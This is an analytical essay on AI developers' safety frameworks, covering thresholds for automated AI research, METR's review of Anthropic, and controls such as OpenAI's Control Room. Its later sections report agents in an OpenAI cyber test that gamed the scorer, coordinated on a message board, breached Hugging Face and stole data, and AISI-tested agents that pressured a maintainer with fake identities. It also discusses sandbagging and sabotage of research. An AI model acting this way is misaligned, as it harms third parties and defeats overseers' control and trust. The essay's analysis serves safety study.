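In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling. Anthropic was finding AI R&D-4 harder to rule out when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two weeks after publishing that assessment, it rewrote the policy and removed the entry-level threshold.

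Anthropic's rewrite of its policy left no formal warning level between ordinary assistance and dramatic acceleration of research. Anthropic may have had good reasons for this. A model that can do an entry-level researcher's work does not necessarily speed up research very much, and a separate threshold still required Anthropic to address the risk that a model might sabotage research. But in the current policy, Anthropic concedes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

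The rewritten policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. This could mean either that capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. It described the change as minor, but the two readings can give very different answers because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

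In July 2026 Anthropic decided that steady or slowing AI progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The invented figures below show how this decision affects when an alarm would be raised. In this example, progress without AI slows because the easiest improvements have already been made.

| Stage | Rate without AI | Multiplied by AI | Rate that Anthropic observes |
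|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

At stage 3, AI is doubling the pace of research, but the observed rate is the same as it was at the start. The observed rate doubles only at stage 5, when AI is multiplying the pace by four. Someone watching the last column would see nothing unusual until stage 4, long after the company had become heavily dependent on AI.

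Anthropic replies that steady progress gives no strong reason to expect runaway acceleration. If a slowdown from other causes keeps offsetting AI's contribution, the trend should continue as before. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, but admits that this has been difficult to define.

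The reply is reasonable for stage 3, but it assumes that the slowdown and the speedup from AI will stay in balance. They have different causes, and in this hypothetical example the slowdown stops at stage 3 while AI keeps improving. A company that tracked the AI multiplier separately would see the change coming. However, the multiplier is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. A doubling of the actual rate of progress can at least be observed.

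Two parts of the wording reduce the delay. Anthropic can count a doubling that it "expects" as well as one it has observed. It also only has to find that automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, which is much easier than proving that automation is the cause.

### Why a developer's own progress counts as evidence

A developer that tests for misuse has to assume that attackers may try harder than its testers did. OpenAI therefore tests models at their strongest settings, with the best available supporting software and almost no refusals. Google also wants its misuse tests to be conservative.

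Google does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. When it assesses its AI research thresholds, it may therefore consider how much AI has sped up its own work, in addition to formal tests.

This distinction is sensible because Google's researchers are skilled at getting useful work out of a model and have strong reasons to try, so they would probably notice if it could greatly speed up their research. Their ordinary work doesn't involve building biological weapons, so it reveals very little about how much the same model would help a terrorist build one.

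The assumption is weaker for companies that are behind in using AI for research, and it could fail for Google if a rival reorganised its own laboratories around AI agents first. Staff also need time to change how they work, so a company's progress may not speed up until months after a model becomes able to accelerate research. A misaligned model could also hide its ability by doing mediocre research, which is one of several ways it might sabotage the work.

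In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that AI R&D capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. As formal tests become less informative, developers will have to rely more on evidence from inside their own laboratories, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

### How much research Claude leads

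Anthropic publishes estimates of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning it does the work under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists the figure among the reasons a critic, Nathan Calvin, gave for doubting the company's caution.

The rise is very fast, but 26% is far from the full replacement that Anthropic's substitution test requires. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings, so rating errors could affect the result. The remaining 74% could include the most difficult work, in which case progress might be slower than the first six months suggest.

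A share of the work is also not a measure of speed. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction *f* of all research work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. If the tasks have to be done one after another, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to help people with much of the work they still lead.

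OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. This description does not establish whether the system has reached OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns the effect on every researcher at the company. A system that handled multi-day tasks might have a smaller effect than a mid-career engineer if researchers had to spend hours explaining and checking the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to build a model by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment research.

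### What METR found inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after an 11-week investigation with access to Anthropic's staff, internal data and scores for unreleased models.

According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

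The estimate is close to Anthropic's doubling, but the interval includes rates that would clearly meet the test and rates that clearly would not. In terms of Anthropic's illustration, 1.5 times the old rate would be a 27-fold yearly scale-up, 1.9 times would be 65-fold, and 2.8 times would be about 470-fold. Benchmark index points do not translate directly into effective scale-up, so these figures show only how wide the uncertainty is.

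The measured acceleration also depends on the choice of baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. AI may already have been contributing significantly towards the end of that period, in which case the acceleration relative to research without AI would be greater than 1.9. That would matter for Anthropic's test, which excludes such contributions from the baseline.

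In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. He reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, and that a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7 times. An acceleration test that relied on released models would have detected much of this acceleration late.

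Anthropic's staff reported a far greater effect on their own work. Those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. Anthropic ruled out in April that its threshold referred to researchers' productivity. Under that reading, these reports would have put the company well past a doubling.

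The reports came from informal polls and interviews, and people are often poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without AI. But even if the staff were right, 12-fold productivity is compatible with a 1.9-fold pace. Under the formula above, this would happen if AI sped up about 52% of the work 12-fold and left the rest unchanged. If AI did that 52% instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only to about 2.1. To reach OpenAI's fivefold rate with a 12-fold gain, AI would have to speed up about 87% of the work.

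That calculation assumes that some of the work stays slow. METR found no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how it ruled them out. METR also found that people remained in control of the research and that most of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

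Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, though it warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" and worsen the risks that concerned METR.

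His argument is serious because publishing the evidence, the usual remedy when evidence is in doubt, could itself accelerate AI research. The argument also matches Anthropic's commercial interest, as he acknowledged. Giving independent reviewers access is a reasonable compromise, but the public then has to trust the few people who have seen the data.

### Anthropic's decision that it had met the threshold

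Experts had begun to disagree with Anthropic's assessments before it revised them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' October assessment, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted by thezvi).

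McCandlish was more cautious. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much, and he promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and had warned in an earlier version of its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day before declaring the threshold met, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's judgment concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of Anthropic's research as a whole.

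The two statements fit the policy's wording, since an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold. They also show how an acceleration threshold differs from a weapons threshold, which testers can apply to a single model by checking, for example, whether Mythos 5.2 would help a novice make a pathogen. The pace of research depends on many models, the people who use them and the computers available for experiments, so Anthropic may have crossed the acceleration threshold without being able to name a model that did.

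Several commitments elsewhere in the policy depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If the determination rests on future models, it is unclear whether any existing model qualifies. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", so expecting to develop one could be enough to trigger that promise if the competitive conditions apply.

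Anthropic decided before several generations of models could confirm the doubling, which avoided some of the delay that critics might expect from a lagging measure. But the decision is harder to check than an observed doubling would be, because it depends partly on forecasts about models that outsiders have never seen.

OpenAI has proposed a more public way to track the pace of progress. *People must remain in control of the future* describes perplexity, which OpenAI wants to use as the basis for industry-wide limits, as the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. OpenAI decided to publish its own progress on this measure despite the commercial sensitivity. If other developers did the same, outsiders could see when one of them began to move faster, though they would still need information from inside the company to tell whether AI was the cause.

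## The safeguards each kind of threshold requires

Once a developer decides that a model has reached a threshold, it has to work out whether to restrain the model's users or the model itself. If the danger is that a terrorist or a criminal will use the model, the developer can screen requests once outsiders get access. If the danger is that the model itself will sabotage research or escape control, the risk begins when the company's own staff start using the model, and screening customers does little to reduce it.

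### What the safeguards act on

OpenAI accepts different arguments for misuse risks and autonomy risks. To show that malicious users can't cause severe harm, it can argue that they can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The usual tools are classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), identity checks and investigators who can ban accounts.

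To show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably behaves well, that monitors would stop a harmful action, or that the model lacks the permissions to carry one out. Safeguards include limits on internet access and credentials, human approval of risky actions, and logs that nobody can edit. OpenAI suggests testing the monitors by having people train a hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and checking how often the monitors detect it.

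One set of safeguards can't replace the other. Banning an account does not restrain a model that the company runs for itself, and a perfectly obedient model may be just what an attacker wants. The two sets overlap somewhat, since refusals and usage monitoring also limit the help a misaligned model can get from other models.

Securing a model's weights protects against both misuse and misalignment. Someone who steals the weights can strip out the safeguards, and a misaligned model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. Google gives both reasons and takes its security levels from a RAND scale, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. Google concedes that RAND did not design the scale for research and misalignment risks, but considers it the most useful reference available. The mismatch matters because a model that works on the company's code already has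 some of the access that a thief would have to break in to get.

### What OpenAI and Google require

The table shows when each safeguard has to be in place. OpenAI requires the High security standard while it is still developing the model.

| Threshold | Safeguards against malicious users | Safeguards against the model's own actions | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Before external deployment | None listed | High standard |
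| OpenAI High, cyber | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment | High standard |
| OpenAI High, self-improvement | None listed | None listed | High standard |
| OpenAI Critical, all three subjects | During development | During development | Critical standard; development halts until OpenAI has specified it and the safeguards |
| Google, Critical levels for misuse | Before external deployment | None listed | Level 2+ |
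| Google, Stealth and Situational Awareness | Can be part of the same package | Before external and high-risk internal deployment | Whatever Google judges adequate |
| Google, research acceleration | Can be part of the same package | Before external and high-risk internal deployment | Level 3 |
| Google, research automation | Can be part of the same package | Before external and high-risk internal deployment | Level 4 |

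Of these thresholds, OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement has the weakest safeguard requirements. OpenAI requires only better security, even though its staff would normally be using such a model throughout the company. It describes a misalignment report under Long-range Autonomy, but only as a potential response.

OpenAI may have reasoned that a model with dangerous autonomy would also be good at hacking, in which case the High cyber threshold would trigger the misalignment safeguards. The two abilities are often likely to occur together, because both depend on programming. But a model can corrupt research without hacking anything. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a model that fudges numbers, hides inconvenient results or steers researchers towards dead ends.

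Google requires a safety case for its research levels before high-risk internal deployment. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Google doesn't require deployment safeguards for further development at any level, so it has no equivalent of OpenAI's halt.

Google recommends stronger security for its AI research thresholds than for its misuse thresholds because a thief could use an automated researcher to build far more powerful systems. For models that accelerate research, it recommends only level 3 security, reasoning that much of the speed-up comes from the company's workflows, which a thief would not get with the weights. For models that fully automate research, it recommends level 4, which involves isolating the weights and strengthening the data centres. Google accepts that level 4 may slow innovation considerably.

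Google can also decide that lower security is adequate, for example if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Extra protection achieves little when an equivalent model is easier to steal elsewhere. But if every company reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak security to justify its own. The exception would be less useful to the first company to automate its research, because no other company would have a similar model for comparison.

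### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic sets out its own plans beside what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical/biological weapons | Maintain its level 3 protections, including classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
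| Novel chemical/biological weapons | Apply equally strong protections to more kinds of use; tell policymakers how to detect and respond to the worst threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about RAND level 4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Publish the systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
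| Automated R&D | Log all critical AI development and use AI to analyse the logs; assess alignment; run ambitious security research; publish the findings with outside review | A strong argument covering attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves, probably with security at about RAND level 4 |

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for non-novel weapons and for misaligned systems, though it guarantees neither. It states no such expectation for the other two thresholds. It now considers its own threshold for automated research met, but there it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk.

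Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans differ most on security. For automated research, it recommends protection against well-resourced attackers, but it plans to complete research projects on how to achieve that protection. A developer could finish such projects and still be unable to stop a state from stealing its models.

Anthropic takes threats from its own staff more seriously than Google does. At the research threshold, it recommends controls that would stop any employee, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's internal usage rules. Google judges that background checks and access restrictions already deal with insider misuse at its misuse levels. This difference is smaller than it looks because the two positions concern different capabilities, and an employee could do much more with an automated researcher than with a chatbot that knows biology.

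For internal deployment, Anthropic relies heavily on disclosing risks after use begins. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant deployment decisions, but the public may learn of the risk only after weeks of use.

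### A model that crosses only one kind of threshold

Suppose a company trains a model that can help novices make known biological weapons but can't work alone for long, deceive its overseers or speed up research. Staff use the model for four months before the company releases it.

At OpenAI, the biology model would need High security during development. Before release, the Safety Advisory Group would review a report on the safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI's leadership would make the final decision. Google would recommend level 2+ security and require a safety case before release. Anthropic would extend its existing classifiers and access controls to the model. Under OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, the four months of internal use would require no special misuse safeguards, and only the security requirements would apply if the company never released the model.

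That is reasonable if the staff are trustworthy. But researchers often test versions without the usual guardrails, as Transformer points out, and a malicious employee could misuse one or pass its weights to a foreign government.

Now suppose the company trains a research model that gives attackers no useful help but does as much work for each researcher as a good engineer would, and doubles the pace of AI progress. In practice such a model would probably also be good at hacking, but setting that aside shows what the research thresholds alone require.

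At OpenAI, the research model would reach High for self-improvement, and the only firm requirement would be High security. Staff could use it throughout the company without additional safeguards against misalignment. No further requirement would apply until the halt at Critical.

Google would recommend level 3 security and require a safety case before any high-risk internal deployment. But because the acceleration level depends on past use, some of the risky use would happen before the safety case was reviewed. The Stealth and Situational Awareness level could trigger an earlier review if Google had noticed those abilities. Google schedules only one capability assessment at a fixed point, before a new model's first external deployment, though it also tests models at other times as it sees fit.

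If Anthropic considered its research threshold met, it would monitor its AI development closely, assess the model's alignment and publish a report with outside review. It would not have to stop using the model in the meantime, except possibly under its separate commitments about competitors.

A company that mistook the research model for a biology model would apply its strongest checks to customers at release, after the model had spent four months writing training code that nobody was required to check for sabotage. If the model had tampered with its successor, withdrawing the original model from sale would not undo the damage.

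A company could also make the opposite mistake and treat the biology model only as an autonomy risk. It would then monitor the model's actions and limit its permissions, but let the public ask it about weapons. A well-aligned model might refuse to answer, but the company would have no classifiers in case it didn't. The company could add classifiers or withdraw the model once it discovered the problem, but that would be too late if it had published the weights or an attack had already happened.

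Unnecessary autonomy safeguards slow a developer's own research, whereas unnecessary misuse safeguards mostly inconvenience customers. A developer under competitive pressure therefore has more reason to doubt that a model has reached an autonomy threshold than a misuse threshold, and outsiders are less able to check whether it has.

### How OpenAI's approach changed after August 2026

When OpenAI wrote version 2 of its framework, it expected to update the text before any of its models reached a Critical level. It announced a rewrite in August but designated Astra under the existing text.

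In its August post on pacing model development, OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable. Constantin reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for this directly, so it must absorb a cost that grows with its own research.

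On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement depends on the kind of training run, so it would apply even if the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI hoped the documents would eventually become full safety cases, but doubted they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

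OpenAI had by then stopped training and testing its most capable models, because one of them had gained limited internet access during training. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run. If a monitor decides to stop the job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

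The 35 seconds start when the monitor decides to intervene, so a slow or mistaken monitor could let a harmful job run for much longer. Stopping the output also does not undo what the model has already done. Still, the control sits outside the research code, which changes often and which the model may be editing.

On 18 November, OpenAI described a process with three stages, each with its own emphasis:

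- *Research.* OpenAI contains the model in isolated environments without live internet access.
- *Internal deployment.* OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.
- *External deployment.* OpenAI protects against both misuse and misalignment at scale.

The middle stage is harder to secure than the first, because staff can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment and live monitoring at this stage, especially to stop models from getting around restrictions or sending out sensitive data.

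This process would handle the research model much better than version 2 does. OpenAI would need a safety case while training it and evidence of its alignment before staff could use it widely. The biology model would get the same containment and monitoring. It hardly needs them, but they would protect OpenAI if the company had misjudged the model's autonomy.

The process also makes internal deployment depend on evidence that is hard to get. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, so the company combines fixed tests, observations of real use and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test required respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what many people would expect.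 Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models but less useful for predicting how often any one of them would misbehave.

Outsiders can observe customer-facing safeguards, but they need the company's permission to inspect internal ones. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to its models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already do business together, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties.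 The arrangements are voluntary, so a developer could limit what the evaluators examine.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not settle who would enforce this. It also reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity, the proposed measure of capability, is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at working alone without reaching the next threshold, so its developer would not have to strengthen the safeguards.

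## Damage done by AI agents that no attacker directed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Misuse thresholds cover harm involving a malicious user, and this case had none, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Autonomy thresholds do not seem to fit the case well either, because the agents were not automating AI research or setting up copies of themselves that could survive outside OpenAI.

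### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. The instructions ruled out any other approach. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full ability, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many found an improvised message board where they could swap ideas with agents OpenAI had meant to isolate them from. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

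Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had reached the internet broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information about the test. They gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account and a rented server belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI gives no estimate of the cost.

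Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

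METR examined the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that scored the test, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Agents on the board had already found a way to work out the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers, without accessing Hugging Face.

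Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits METR's account of the motives, but many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

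METR's numbers on motives are more precise than its evidence supports. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records and had no time to check its classification of motives in detail. METR also noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made METR's account too charitable to the agents.

### Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute

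Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. It had asked agents to solve a challenge on simulated computer networks, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

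Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that several cases had come close to causing it and that human vigilance had prevented it.

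AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

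AISI later tested for this kind of behaviour in a simulation and reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), with OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that in outside evaluations Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without approval.

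OpenAI's own test modelled on the breach, in which the tasks were difficult or impossible, had the opposite result. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. (The 56% that OpenAI has also published for GPT-5.6 Sol apparently comes from a different version or measure of the test.)

Both results could be right. OpenAI's test closely resembled an incident the company had just studied, whereas AISI's test gave the model a different opportunity to misbehave. AISI's figures also count completed attacks, so they partly reflect how skilled each model was.

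### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do when someone gets the best out of it. Propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation, including things that nobody asked for. When no attacker directs the damage, the expected harm depends on both:

$$\text{expected harm} = n \times q \times c \times D$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, *q* is the chance that the model attempts something harmful in a run, *c* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from each successful attempt. Propensity determines *q*, and capability mostly determines *c*.

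AISI's 29.2% and 6.3% are estimates of *q* × *c*. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 97% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%, and the difference between the two estimates would be due entirely to skill. A large gap in skill is plausible, since Astra exploited ten times as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol on Sandbox Bench.

For misuse, a developer can largely ignore *q* because the attacker supplies the intention. Someone who wants to steal data will rephrase a request, try again or remove the model's refusals. The developer can therefore assume that someone will try to misuse the model and assess only how much it would help them. A tendency to refuse still matters as a safeguard that the developer adds once a model reaches the threshold.

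When there is no attacker, the developer can't make that assumption. A model that always stayed within its instructions would not have attacked Hugging Face, however capable it was and however long OpenAI let it run, but a less capable model that often ignored its limits could cause trouble every day.

Agents' skill may also grow faster than their behaviour improves. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If *q* halved while *c* rose tenfold, the number of harmful successes would rise fivefold. Even with no change in skill, running twice as many agents would cancel the improvement.

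Propensity is harder to measure because it can change a lot with the situation. The 700 attackers were a small percentage of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours joined in. OpenAI later estimated that the instructions and supporting software in its products could cut the tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. A test of agents working alone, or with the usual product safeguards, might have found almost nothing wrong.

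The formula is also too simple for agents that communicate. The share of agents participating rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent shared a way into Hugging Face's systems. Several hundred agents can therefore misbehave at once, even if the average rate of misbehavior across separate tests is low.

### Which thresholds the case would have met

Capability thresholds classify models, so the breach is relevant to them as evidence of what the two models could do. The table uses the definitions in force in July 2026.

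| Threshold or category | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber High | Yes | OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and the agents automated an attack on a defended company |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Arguably | The agents devised the attack themselves, but hundreds of them worked together |
| OpenAI, Long-range Autonomy | Probably | The agents carried out a long attack without human direction, but this Research Category has no threshold levels |
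| OpenAI, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | No | The agents relied on hacking and did no severe harm |
| Google, Cyber uplift 1 | Unclear | The answer depends on how much harm human attackers could do with the models |
| Google, Stealth and Situational Awareness | Probably | It would be hard to rule out that such models could undermine human control |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Probably not | OpenAI did not rely heavily on the research model or give it extensive sensitive access |
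| All biological, chemical, manipulation and AI research thresholds | No | The breach provides no evidence of these capabilities |

The only threshold that clearly matches is therefore a misuse threshold, High for cyber. It did not prevent the breach, partly because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against the model's own actions only for large-scale internal deployment. Tens of thousands of agents is certainly large-scale, but OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment, especially since only a few employees used the research model.

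The breach is also evidence that the research model reached the Critical level, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and nobody had even set the goal of attacking Hugging Face. However, METR thought the group of agents had achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. OpenAI's definition refers to a model and doesn't specify whether hundreds of cooperating copies count. OpenAI's technical report does not assign the research model a level.

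Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level is the best match among the autonomy thresholds. The agents learned a lot about how their test worked, and METR found faked output in about 7% of the records. But they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them, wrote openly about their deceptions and rarely tried to hide anything from people. They would probably still reach the level, because it is enough that Google cannot rule out the danger. However, Google's safeguards for internal use apply only to high-risk deployment, and neither of its examples of such deployment clearly includes a cyber test.

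Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how much access a system has, and the agents took access that OpenAI had never granted. Within 13 hours of first running their own code at Hugging Face, they had administrator-level control over several groups of machines. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether seized access counts. If it does, a model could move much closer to the threshold in less than a day without any decision by the company.

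OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to describing the event, because its definition of loss of control includes a model that evades its developer's controls. But it covers only some internal use, and neither the breach nor the AISI incident is known to have reached its minimum for harm. Both fell far short of the *Preparedness Framework*'s much higher minimum. The limited damage is weak evidence of what the models could have done, because the agents at Hugging Face were looking for information and had no reason to be destructive.

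### A missing threshold or a failure of testing

There is a strong case for blaming the tests. OpenAI combined impossible tasks with weak safeguards and let many agents run for days. AISI allowed open internet access and later admitted it had been too slow to reconsider this as models improved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. On this view, developers should fix their tests and reserve thresholds for catastrophes.

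The agents also kept trying to get around their limits, which containment failures do not explain. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security. In a training run for the research model, agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing systems they were not supposed to use, and this became more common as training went on. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes breaches during misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic.

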